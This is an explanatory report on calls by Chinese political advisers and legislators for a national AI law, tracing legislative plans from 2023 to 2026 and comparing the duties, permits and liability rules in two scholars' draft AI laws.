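# CPPCC members' calls for a national Artificial Intelligence Law in China

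## Who makes law in China, and how the AI law entered the official plans

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. Since 2023, members of its National Committee have used their annual session to call for a national law on artificial intelligence. China still has no such law, and its regulators govern AI mainly through ministry rules. In June 2023, the State Council, the country's cabinet, put a draft AI law on a list of bills to prepare, but no draft has yet reached the legislature. Among the CPPCC members who want legislation, some ask for one comprehensive law soon, some ask for a law that mainly promotes the industry, and others would start with narrower regulations.

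CPPCC members cannot pass an AI law themselves. The effect of their calls depends on other institutions and on the legislative plans those institutions publish every year.

### Advisers and deputies

The CPPCC National Committee has a little over 2,000 members, who are nominated rather than elected. They include scientists, company founders, lawyers, artists and clergy as well as officials. The committee meets in Beijing each March, at the same time as the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, which has nearly 3,000 deputies. Chinese media call the two meetings the Two Sessions. The full NPC meets for about a week. Its Standing Committee, a permanent body that meets roughly every two months, reviews and passes most laws between these annual sessions.

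Any CPPCC member can write a proposal (提案), alone or with colleagues. The CPPCC's proposals committee screens it and sends it to the government department responsible for the subject. That department must reply in writing, normally within a few months. It may take up the idea or decline, and the procedure ends there either way. Ministries do take up ideas like this, but proposals don't oblige anyone to draft a law, however many are submitted.

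NPC deputies have a stronger instrument, the deputies' bill (议案). It takes 30 deputies, or a whole provincial delegation, to file one. The bill goes to the Presidium, the group that runs the NPC's session, which can put it on the agenda or hand it to one of the legislature's special committees. In practice it does the second. The committee must then examine the bill and report on it to the Standing Committee. (Deputies can also file simple suggestions, 建议, which work much like CPPCC proposals and which news reports often confuse with bills.)

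The NPC Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee's *全国人民代表大会监察和司法委员会关于第十四届全国人民代表大会第一次会议主席团交付审议的代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (2024) is an ordinary record of such an examination. After the March 2023 session the committee had 37 deputies' bills, 23 asking for five new laws and 14 for changes to eight existing ones. It consulted the Supreme People's Court, the Ministry of Public Security and others, contacted the sponsors, and reviewed the bills one by one on 18 September 2023. For 32 of them, it answered that the subject was already in a legislative plan. Seventeen of the 37 asked for a law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, which the committee was itself drafting. The Standing Committee adopted that law on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Even with many deputies asking for it and a committee already drafting it, the law passed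 more than three and a half years after the 2023 session.

A committee can recommend that the subject of a deputies' bill be included in the legislative plan, and this committee reported doing so. A CPPCC proposal has no comparable route into the legislature.

### What rank of rule China already has

Chinese legal rules have ranks, and a lower one may not contradict a higher one. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass. Next are administrative regulations, which the State Council issues on its own authority, and then the rules of individual ministries. On its own, a ministry rule can provide only for a warning, public criticism or a fine up to a limit the State Council sets. Heavier penalties require a regulation or a law. Only a law can define a crime or establish the basic institutions of civil law, so anyone who wants new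 principles of liability for damage done by AI is in effect asking for a law.

Most of the AI rules in force are ministry rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the three main ones jointly with other agencies:

- provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022
- provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated or altered text, images, sound and video, in force since 10 January 2023
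- interim measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023

The last of these build on existing laws, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) notes. Measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. One rank up, the State Council's regulation on network data security, in force since 1 January 2025, has an article on training data for generative AI. At the top rank, a 2025 amendment added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but China has no separate law on AI.

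### June 2023: a draft AI law to be prepared

Each year, the NPC Standing Committee publishes a legislative work plan covering the bills it expects to handle, and the State Council publishes one covering what its ministries will draft. Both plans have a main list followed by a list of preparatory projects. *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023), by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, calls these "backup projects" and says they will most likely pass eventually but are unlikely to be reviewed that year.

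The Standing Committee released its 2023 plan on 29 May. It scheduled 35 bills for review and kept another 25 in reserve. NPC Observer's list of the ten new laws in reserve includes laws on telecommunications and cybercrime, but none on AI.

Eight days later, on 6 June, the State Council issued its own plan. Its annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), first lists 17 numbered bills for submission to the Standing Committee and names the ministry drafting each one in brackets. An unnumbered paragraph then lists 34 more bills under the words 预备提请全国人大常委会审议, "prepare to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation", without naming any drafters. The draft AI law (人工智能法草案) is the 25th of these.

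Several news outlets took this to mean that a draft would be submitted in 2023. Feng (2023), in the South China Morning Post's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, reported that a draft would be ready for lawmakers within the year, among "more than 50 measures up for review". The total exceeds 50 only if the 17 bills to be submitted are added to the 34 to be prepared. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) also reported that the draft would be submitted in 2023. TechNode's *China includes AI law in this year's legislative work plan* (2023) expected a submission too, but noted that there was no specific timeline. The State Council (2023) mentioned only the 17 draft laws in its own English notice. The legislature expected to review the AI bill had published a plan the week before that did not include one.

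The listing is easy to misread in English because "prepare to submit" sounds imminent. A bill listed as preparatory can still become law. The law on national development plans was in the same paragraph of 34 items, and the State Council submitted it in February 2025 and the NPC passed it in March 2026. The telecommunications law was also in that paragraph, but in 2026 it was still a preparatory project in both bodies' plans. In June 2023 there was no way to tell whether the AI law would advance or remain a preparatory project.

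Li Zonghui, a legal scholar at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told Global Times that the State Council's 2017 AI development plan had already called for an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethics.

### The five-year plan and the lists of 2024

On 7 September 2023 the Standing Committee released the plan for its full term, which ends in 2028 (translated in full by NPC Observer, 2023). Category I contains 79 draft laws that the Standing Committee plans to take up during the term. The 51 in Category II will follow when conditions are ripe, and Category III covers areas that need more study. None of the 130 numbered projects is an AI law. The closing paragraph of Category I mentions AI, in a commitment to schedule any legislation that proves necessary to advance several aims, including "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展).

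Supporters of an AI law could find that clause encouraging or discouraging. It belongs to the top category and lets the Standing Committee take up an AI bill at any time. But it also covers national defence, regional development and foreign-related law, and it provides equally for new laws and changes to existing ones. Two related laws fared better, as a digital economy promotion law and the telecommunications law each have a numbered entry in Category II. But the five-year plan does not bind the Standing Committee. NPC Observer describes it as a set of guidelines, which the yearly plans adjust.

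AI entered those yearly plans in 2024. The NPC Standing Committee's leaders finalised its *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024) on 16 April. The plan's preparatory list ends with "legislative projects" on several broad subjects, including the healthy development of AI. Under the plan, the bodies concerned were to press on with research and drafting (抓紧开展调研和起草工作), with review to follow as circumstances allowed (视情安排审议). NPC Observer (2024) counted 23 backup projects with titles in the plan. AI was not among them because it was listed only as a subject on which a bill might later be written.

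The State Council went further in its 2024 plan, issued on 9 May, which named the draft AI law. The plan listed 21 bills to submit and 30 administrative regulations to write or revise, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). Geopolitechs (2024) reported that the AI law was "once again" a preparatory project for submission to the Standing Committee. The law firm Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) repeated the earlier misreading, stating that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024.

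### 2025: the named bill disappears

In March 2025 the NPC Standing Committee promised in its annual work report to "intensify research" on legislation for emerging sectors. *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025* (Changhao, 2025) reproduces the passage, which lists AI with big data, autonomous driving, aerospace and other sectors. The final version of the Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), dated 18 April, again places the healthy development of AI at the end of the preparatory list, in the same words as the year before.

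The State Council's wording did change. Its *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), dated 4 May, lists 16 bills for submission, 25 more to prepare, and 30 administrative regulations. An AI law is in none of these lists, nor among the regulations to prepare. The plan now mentions AI legislation only in one short sentence at the end of the paragraph on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

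*Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), by Trivium China, a consultancy that tracks Chinese policy, took this to mean that the law had not moved up in priority. That seems too mild, because in 2023 and 2024 the State Council had committed itself to a named bill, though only at the preparatory stage. In 2025 it committed itself to "legislative work", which could produce one or more laws or administrative regulations. The published text doesn't explain the change, but it is marked as abridged, so the full plan may contain more.

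In the same plan, the State Council also promised to "advance" legislation on outbound investment (推进对外投资立法), again without naming a bill. A year later that subject had become a numbered project, but as an administrative regulation. An AI project could also end up as an administrative regulation rather than a law.

### 2026: "comprehensive legislation"

Officials at the Two Sessions of March 2026 promised research on AI legislation. According to Global Times (2026), Zhao Leji, the chairman of the Standing Committee, said in its work report on 9 March that it would strengthen research on legislation in AI and other fields. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the newspaper that AI legislation was a new challenge for China and a hard problem everywhere, because lawmakers had to balance regulating the technology against safeguarding it. On 12 March the justice minister, He Rong,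 said that China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and for the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. According to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026), the minister also promised regulations on airspace management within the year, but gave no such date for AI legislation.

Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that both yearly plans came out on 11 May. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. The healthy development of AI is at the end of the preparatory list for the third year running, this time next to cyberbullying.

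The State Council's language was stronger than the year before. In the translation printed in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated". The word "comprehensive" is new and suggests a single broad instrument, though the State Council still did not call that instrument a law. The same sentence also promises better rules on AI's main uses and on its inputs, such as data, computing power and algorithms, so it offered some support both to members who wanted one broad law and to those who wanted narrow regulations. However, the State Council had 14 bills to submit and 28 to prepare, and an AI law was not among them.

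On 27 May the vice-minister of justice Wu Zeng went through the government's legislative work for the year at a press conference, which Ji (2026) reported for state television in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. The government would "enact" (制定) regulations for a unified national market and "amend" (修改) the Customs Law, while on comprehensive AI legislation it would "speed up research and advance" (加快研究推进). This goes slightly further than the research He Rong had spoken of in March, but does not commit the government to producing a text.

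At a press conference on 31 July, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that it would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", according to the headline of ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The spokesman's briefing revived a title that had dropped out of the State Council's plan in 2025. After another of the commission's briefings, on 3 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI and that the country still had no unified national law on the subject. The commission does draft some bills, such as the one on national development plans, but the State Council's published lists do not name a drafter for an AI law.

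No AI bill appears to have reached a first reading by early December 2026. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes the bills before the Standing Committee in late August, and the closest to AI legislation is a chapter on autonomous vehicles in the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. At the session that closed on 6 November, the Standing Committee did vote on ratifying an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

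Two other laws passed at that November session show how quickly a bill can move. The law against cross-border corruption, a numbered item in the 2026 plan, had its first reading in August and passed in November. The law on Antarctic activities, which passed on the same day, took longer. It was a preparatory project in the 2025 plan, listed in the same paragraph as AI. New laws normally go through three readings, as Feng noted, so a bill introduced during 2027 could still pass before the Standing Committee's term ends in 2028. If it did not, the next Standing Committee could take it up, as the present one did with 17 projects from its predecessor.

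## Proposals for a national law from CPPCC members and NPC deputies

When the Two Sessions opened in March 2023, ChatGPT was about three months old and no legislative plan yet listed an AI law. That month, nine CPPCC members filed a joint proposal on chatbots. One of them, Gao Xinbo, president of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, explained it in iChongqing's *Reform Education to Foster Responsible Use of ChatGPT*. They wanted the government to support a Chinese equivalent of ChatGPT for education and to set standards for it. Gao said ChatGPT was trained mainly on English text and answered technical questions much more precisely in English. The members asked for regulations to keep a domestic system in line with China's values and teaching needs, but did not ask for a national AI law.

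No CPPCC proposal for a national AI law is documented from 2023, though one may exist, because the public mostly learns of proposals from members' newspaper interviews. The earliest documented call came from NPC deputies. NPC Observer's *January 2024* newsletter (Changhao, 2024) describes a bill that Fang Lan and other deputies filed at the March 2023 session. Citing problems of safety, ethics and privacy, they wanted an AI law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, set up a supervision system and further international cooperation. The NPC's Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee replied that government agencies had begun preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. It hoped that an AI law could enter a yearly plan "when the conditions are ripe".

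### Zhang Yi's proposal of March 2024

Zhang Yi is a CPPCC member from Shanghai and a senior partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. His 2024 proposal aimed to improve the governance of algorithms in general, and an AI law was only one of its remedies. But the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News reported it under the headline *尽快出台《人工智能法》* (2024), or "Enact the AI Law as soon as possible". By then a draft AI law had been on the State Council's preparatory list for nine months, so Zhang was asking the government to speed up a law it had already promised to prepare.

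Zhang first found that the special provisions on algorithms had low legal force and were hard to enforce. His main example was the term "service provider" (服务提供者). He said the rules did not distinguish between the company that develops a model, the one that runs the platform and the one that supplies technical support, so it could be unclear who was responsible when something went wrong. This criticism applies less to the deep synthesis provisions, which name technical supporters separately and give them some duties, than to the interim measures on generative AI, which place nearly all their duties on a single "provider".

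People harmed by an algorithm also found it hard to understand what had happened and to collect evidence of it. Someone who suspects a shopping app of charging them more than other customers, for instance, normally sees only their own price. Officials in turn found it hard to establish that a violation had occurred. Zhang compared the resulting policies to fighting a war on paper (纸上谈兵). China also had no single regulator for algorithms. Each department supervised its own field, so some matters had several supervisors and others had none. Rapid changes in generative AI added new difficulties.

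His remedy had two layers. A national AI law would set out general principles and the rules common to all algorithms. Below it, targeted regulations would deal with particular technologies and fields of use, according to how risky each one was. Zhang added several measures to make this work:

- Companies would disclose how their algorithms work through examples and flow charts that an ordinary person can follow.
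- Users would get a "one-click off" button for recommendations, in a prominent place.
- Regulators would sort AI and algorithms into risk levels and supervise each level differently.
- Regulators would use sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under supervision and with some room for error, and would draw on the market to make up for their own lack of technical means.
- The departments concerned would supervise algorithms jointly, through a stronger system of joint meetings that also connected national and local authorities.

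Some of these requests were more modest than they look. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms already require platforms to let users turn recommendations off, and Zhang wanted the button to be easy to find. To address the lack of a regulator, he asked for better coordination between existing departments rather than a new agency. The proposal, as the newspaper reports it, also does not fully solve the problem of evidence. A flow chart may help users understand how a recommendation system works in general, but it will not prove what the system did in one person's case. To solve that problem, a law would have to give victims access to the company's records or make the company prove that it was not at fault, and the newspaper mentions neither.

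The argument about rank is stronger, since better drafting cannot give a ministry rule the force of a law. Some people who see a comprehensive law as less urgent agree with Zhang on this, including Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who prefers to legislate field by field first. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi recommended raising the ministry rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank in due course.

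In South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024), Zhang also warned that "overbearing legal intervention" could hold back the industry while global competition was intensifying. He wanted the law to define clearly what was illegal and leave companies free to explore everything else. This fits with his call for a quick AI law only if that law has fairly few detailed rules, as a statute of common principles could. But general principles seldom specify exactly what is illegal, so most of the clarity Zhang wanted would have to come from the targeted regulations beneath the statute.

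The same article suggests that legislation was not the main concern of those who spoke about AI at the 2024 session. Yu Xiaohui, a CPPCC member who heads a research academy backed by the industry ministry, wanted a unified national market for computing power. Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member and researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted the state to coordinate work on a "sovereign" large language model. Lou Xiangping, who ran China Mobile's Henan branch, proposed holding chatbot operators accountable for mishaps, which was closer to Zhang Yi's complaint about responsibility.

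A year later Zhang was more flexible about the kind of rule he wanted. Cao (2025), in *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, quotes him after the release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-source model. Zhang still listed discriminatory algorithms, privacy violations and weak data security among the problems, and added that hackers or viruses could turn an AI system into a danger to public order or national security. For urgent problems, however, he now suggested interpreting current laws or asking regulators to issue guidance. For particular uses of AI, he proposed pilot programmes and sandboxes, or local legislation and ministry rules, the kind of low-ranking rule he had found too weak in 2024.

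Zhang still wanted legislation to impose duties on providers of AI products and services, make clear who is accountable, and sort applications by risk. He also gave it a new purpose, to "counter foreign containment" and help China take part in writing international rules. But he does not call for an AI law by name in Cao's article. The upper layer of his plan had become less definite since 2024, though he had added several new instruments to the lower layer.

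### Li Jinghong and a law to promote AI

In March 2025, Li Jinghong, a CPPCC member and professor at Tsinghua University, planned to propose an AI Promotion Law rather than an Artificial Intelligence Law, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics as China's 'two sessions'* (2025).

Li argued that Chinese society was divided over AI. The public had reacted strongly to self-driving taxis, people feared for traditional jobs, and some users were abusing the technology illegally. Li believed this hindered research and the growth of the industry. The law should therefore focus on effective use of AI, services that reach everyone, innovation and training talent, along with protecting employment and cooperating internationally. Li also wanted it to address poor public understanding of AI, slow coordination of laws and policies, a shortage of good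 data, and weak protection of data, copyright and other intellectual property.

Zhang and Li both mentioned the abuse of AI, but Zhang was concerned about victims who could not prove their case, while Li was concerned that abuse had damaged the industry's reputation. Li's list, as Global Times reports it, includes no regulator, penalties or rules on who pays for damage.

The kind of law Li wanted has a standard form in China, the promotion law (促进法). It places most of its duties on the government, which has to fund research, build facilities, open up data or train people, and it contains few punishments. A law to control AI would instead place most duties on companies and punish those that failed to meet them. Chinese statutes often combine both approaches, so the two kinds of law differ largely in how much of each they contain.

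Shenzhen already has a local regulation to promote its AI industry, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), which the city's legislature passed on 30 August 2022 and which took effect that November. Apart from the general and final provisions, four of its five chapters are about support, covering basic research and technology development, infrastructure, new uses for AI, and general promotion and guarantees. The fifth is about governance. The first article lists the regulation's aims in a similar order, with high-quality development of the industry first, the spread of AI through the economy and society second, and orderly regulation last. The scholars' draft of March 2024 puts more emphasis on regulation, with compliance duties, supervision of "critical AI" and penalties, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

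A promotion law modeled on Shenzhen's would do little to fix the weaknesses Zhang described unless its governance chapter included real penalties. If people dislike self-driving taxis because they expect drivers to lose their jobs, a law that speeds up the use of AI could also increase public opposition. Li presumably intends the part on protecting employment to address this, but Global Times gives no detail about how it would work.

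Part of Li's programme also overlapped with the Digital Economy Promotion Law, a bill that the NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee had been working on with 18 other agencies since May 2024. NPC deputies wanted that law to settle who may own, use and profit from data, which would help with the data shortage that Li complained about. *February 2025* (Changhao, 2025) gives the details. With that bill in progress, an AI Promotion Law would need some other purpose, and the parts on employment and public understanding look the most distinctive.

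At the same session, Lü Hongbing, a CPPCC member and partner at Grandall Law Firm, preferred to begin with administrative regulations rather than a law.

Calls for legislation continued in June 2026, when Liu Jiaqiang spoke to the CPPCC's standing committee on behalf of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of the eight minor parties that work under the Communist Party's leadership. People's Daily summarized the speech in *全国政协十四届常委会第十七次会议大会发言摘编* (2026). Liu asked for dedicated AI legislation (专项立法) that would define responsibilities and the principles of supervision, with prompt supporting rules for the fastest-changing fields and requirements that vary by use. This is close to the two layers Zhang proposed in 2024. Liu also wanted sandboxes in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other pilot zones. Liu paid more attention than Zhang to the officials who would enforce the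 rules, proposing a national technical platform for safety testing, risk monitoring and algorithm filing that local regulators could use, and more specialist staff for those regulators.

### The deputies' bills and the "framework draft"

NPC deputies also kept filing bills for an AI law, and their purpose changed from year to year. Fang Lan's 2023 bill was largely about rights and ethics. In 2024, Fang Yan and other deputies filed a bill that, according to Changhao's summary, sought to regulate the development and use of AI, and especially to strengthen the protection of state secrets and prevent espionage carried out with AI. Neither Zhang nor Li made that a central aim, although Zhang mentioned national security in 2025.

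The bill went to the same committee as Fang Lan's, which this time replied that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting of an AI law and had produced a "framework draft". The committee was also doing its own research and promised to press those responsible to draft faster.

It is unclear how much text a "framework draft" contains. In replies to other bills filed in 2024, the environment ministry had "completed" a draft law on climate change, and the civil affairs ministry had a "preliminary recommended draft" on child welfare. A framework draft sounds less advanced than either, perhaps an outline of chapters and main principles. Still, the reply was much more favorable than the one to deputies who wanted a law on computer chips. The planning agency told them that the need for such a law required more study, and the committee handling that bill agreed.

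A complete draft can take years to become law. Changhao reports that the environment committee had already finished a draft law on Antarctic activities when deputies asked for one in 2023, but the law passed only in November 2026. The State Council dropped the named AI bill from its plan only a few months after the framework draft became publicly known. The science ministry may have continued working on its draft, or another body, such as the National Development and Reform Commission, may have taken over.

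In 2025 the emphasis moved towards helping the industry. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* reports that on 17 June the newspaper Legal Daily carried a front-page headline about several NPC deputies proposing an AI law and a "comprehensive and scientific" legal framework. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), the proposed law would support innovation with state funding and favourable financial policies. BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* describes the aim as helping China become a global AI power. On those points the deputies were closer to Li Jinghong than to Fang Yan, though they also wanted a unified framework.

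The English accounts from BABL AI and Digital Policy Alert make the deputies' proposal sound more official than it was. BABL AI's headline attributes it to the legislature itself, while Legal Daily's headline attributes it to deputies. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Standing Committee announced a motion, which it lists as "under deliberation". In June, a special committee would still have been examining the deputies' bill, and the Standing Committee had no draft law to debate.

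Deputies filed 268 bills in 2025, but Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the AI law in the committees' year-end reports. Nothing further came out about the framework draft. Deputies tried again in March 2026. Guo Zhenhua, who headed the group handling their bills, told China Daily that they were calling for laws on AI, the digital economy, the low-altitude economy and national laboratories.

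The deputy Ma Yide, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought a separate AI law would be too narrow. He told Cao in 2025 that data, personal information and AI were too closely connected to handle "in isolation". He praised the existing laws on personal information and data security but found them unsystematic, and suggested a special legislative plan for the whole digital field. His proposal is broader than Zhang's or Li's and would probably take longer, since the government would have to work out how several laws fit together before it finished any of them.

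### Replies to the CPPCC members

No government department appears to have published a reply to a CPPCC proposal for an AI law, though Zhang and Li may well have received replies privately. The only detailed official responses on record are to NPC deputies, and news of the framework draft came out in one of those responses.

Officials sometimes respond to a CPPCC member's proposal by speaking with the member directly. Shi Guilu, a member and the chairman of a property and investment group, proposed a law on barrier-free access for disabled and older people. In an article posted by Beijing Jiaotong University, Shi recalled that an official from the legislature's drafting office then got in touch and explained the work already done on such a law. The Standing Committee passed the law in June 2023, and Shi called it the best return on the effort. Drafting was already under way when the official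 contacted Shi, so the proposal may have added support for the law rather than prompted it.

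## What the scholars' drafts would put into the law

No CPPCC member appears to have published the text of an AI law, and the official framework draft is not public either. The only complete texts come from two groups of academics. Both texts provide for regulators, duties and fines, but neither has any official standing.

One is the Model Law (示范法) from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. Zhou Hui, deputy director of its research office for internet and information law, led the team, which published version 1.0 in August 2023. According to the DigiChina forum on the draft, the team offered it as a reference for legislative work and expected to write a version 2.0. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) dates version 1.1 to September 2023 and version 2.0 to 16 April 2024. The team released the latest known version,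 3.0, at a China Law Society forum on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025), and an English version followed in June.

The other group published its draft, Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), on 16 March 2024. Six of its seven drafters were academics from six universities, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. The seventh, Cheng Ying, was an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under the industry ministry. The draft seems to exist in only one version.

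### The Model Law and its negative list

Version 1.0, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has 73 articles and relies on a "negative list" (负面清单) of AI products and services. Article 24 allows items on the list with a permit, although Johanna Costigan, a writer in the DigiChina forum, described them as off-limits. A company would need the permit before it began research on a listed product.

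A national AI authority would write and update the list (Article 23). It would weigh how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much damage could follow if someone attacked, altered, stole or misused it. Read literally, that test leaves out a system that makes dangerous mistakes without anyone having tampered with it.

Only a company established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, could apply for a permit. It would also need specialist staff, an ethics review system, emergency plans and enough money (Article 25). The authority would have 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10 days (Article 27). If a technical improvement or a new use changed the risk, the company would have to apply again (Article 29). A company that updates its model every few months could have to do this often.

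For anything not on the list, the provider would only have to register, by filing its contact details, the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment within ten working days after launch (Article 44).

The authority, called the National AI Office in Article 12, would be responsible for both developing and managing AI. It would set standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). It would also run regulatory sandboxes (Article 56), which Zhang Yi had also asked for.

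Under the Model Law, developers and providers share some duties, such as testing for safety before release (Article 33) and preventing harmful bias (Article 37). Providers must also tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 35), keep automatic logs (Article 47) and audit their systems at least every two years (Article 46). Developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on, must set up a body made up mostly of outside members to supervise their work and publish a yearly social responsibility report (Article 43).

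A company that breaks these rules and refuses to correct the violation faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the limit is 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). The cross-references in version 1.0 are unreliable. Article 61 applies to violations of Articles 34 to 51, a range that leaves out the duty to test before release and includes the list of the regulator's own tasks. The drafters probably renumbered the articles without updating this reference.

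Version 2.0 reduced the paperwork. Zhou Hui explained the changes in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a set of short essays by drafters of both texts. Listed products would still need a permit, but providers of anything else would register only once they had a certain number of users, and companies that only did research and development would not register at all. Version 2.0 also added a tax credit for spending on safety, an ethics committee, and special duties for state bodies and platform operators.

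### "Critical AI" in the March 2024 draft

Zhang and colleagues' draft requires developers and providers to assess the security risks of every product before offering it, covering bias, effects on people's rights and whether the protective measures suit the risk (Article 42). They can do this themselves or hire someone else, and must keep the report for three years. The draft has no negative list and no general permit, and developers and providers generally need a licence only where another law or regulation requires one (Article 49).

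A longer set of duties applies to "critical AI" (关键人工智能), which Article 50 defines as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids
- AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
- other cases named in laws or administrative regulations

The draft does not give the thresholds for foundation models. Regulators would decide which systems are critical and announce the results (Article 62), and the provider would then have seven working days to register (Article 53). A powerful system could therefore be on the market before regulators had classified it, assessed only by the company itself. Providers of critical AI would also need a security unit with a named person in charge (Article 52), an annual risk assessment (Article 54) and an emergency plan (Article 56).

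Articles 69 to 77 add rules for particular kinds of AI, whether or not they are critical. For example, autonomous vehicles need a licence for road tests and operation (Article 75), and news services that use AI need a system for reviewing what they publish (Article 71). Article 77 covers "general AI", which Article 94 defines as AI with broad cognitive abilities and uses in many fields. Its developers must keep it safe through value alignment (methods that make a system act in line with human values), assess its safety regularly and report the results to the regulator.

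Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted works without asking or paying the copyright owner. The use must differ from the work's original purpose or function, must not affect the work's normal use, and must not unreasonably harm the owner. Most disputes would probably be about the last condition. An illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image generator could argue that the generator competes with them for commissions. The developer must also mark the source of the data conspicuously, and the draft does not explain how to do that for a model trained on billions of pages.

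Cheng Ying defended this approach in the essays. Cheng wrote that, according to research, Chinese developers trained mostly on foreign open-source datasets and copyright kept them from good Chinese material such as the academic database CNKI. Zhou Hui also wanted exceptions for training data, but named statutory licensing as well as fair use. Under a statutory licence in Chinese copyright law, the user doesn't need permission but must pay.

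The March 2024 draft also has broad exemptions. Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the whole law, and leaves military AI to separate rules. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, argued in the essays that university laboratories could not meet the law's duties and that open-source developers could not control what others did with their models. He is right about open-source developers, but the same is true when their models are very capable. Under the exemption, an open-source model such as DeepSeek's R1 might escape the duties for critical AI and general AI no matter how powerful it was.

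Wang and colleagues describe the March 2024 draft as more flexible and favourable to innovation, and the Model Law as more centralised and precautionary. That is mostly right, but the March 2024 draft has the higher maximum fine, at 5 percent of revenue instead of 4 (Article 82). Under both texts, a company with an effective compliance system can receive a reduced punishment or none (Article 93 in the March 2024 draft, Article 69 in the Model Law).

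### An example: a recipe app and a peanut allergy

Suppose Company A trains a large language model and sells access to Company B, which uses it to run a recipe app. A user tells the app about a peanut allergy, the app recommends a sauce that contains peanuts, and the user is hospitalized. The user can't tell whether B's app failed to pass the allergy on to A's model or the model failed to account for it.

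Before release, the two companies would have these main duties:

| | Model Law 1.0 | March 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Official permission | A permit for whatever is on the negative list (Art. 24) | None, unless another law or regulation requires a licence (Art. 49) |
| Company A (model) | Test for safety (Art. 33), manage risks and share risk records with B (Art. 38), set rules for using the model (Art. 43) | Assess risks (Art. 42), improve training data (Art. 45), sign a contract with B on permitted uses and liability (Art. 90); if the model counts as general AI, also report safety assessments to the regulator (Art. 77) |
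| Company B (app) | Test for safety (Art. 33), manage risks (Art. 38), inform users (Art. 35), register after launch (Art. 44) | Assess risks (Art. 42), tell users about the app's limits and risks (Art. 33) |

A recipe app is unlikely to be on a negative list or to count as critical AI. A's model might be either.

After the accident, the Model Law requires B to act at once, report to the regulator and notify A. If A finds that the problem arose in development, it must warn its other customers and suspend the product until it has solved the problem (Article 34). The user can claim compensation from A, B or both under Article 66. A company that failed in its duties under the law must pay unless it can prove it was not at fault.

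This only partly helps the user. The company has to disprove fault, but the article also makes it liable only if it failed to fulfil a duty, and the user may have to prove that failure. If B never tested how the app handles allergies, the evidence is in B's files. The Model Law also has no rule for dividing damages between A and B, so a court would have to use general civil law.

Under the March 2024 draft, if the app is critical, B must prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). Otherwise, B pays the user only if it failed in its duties under the law, which the user would presumably have to prove.

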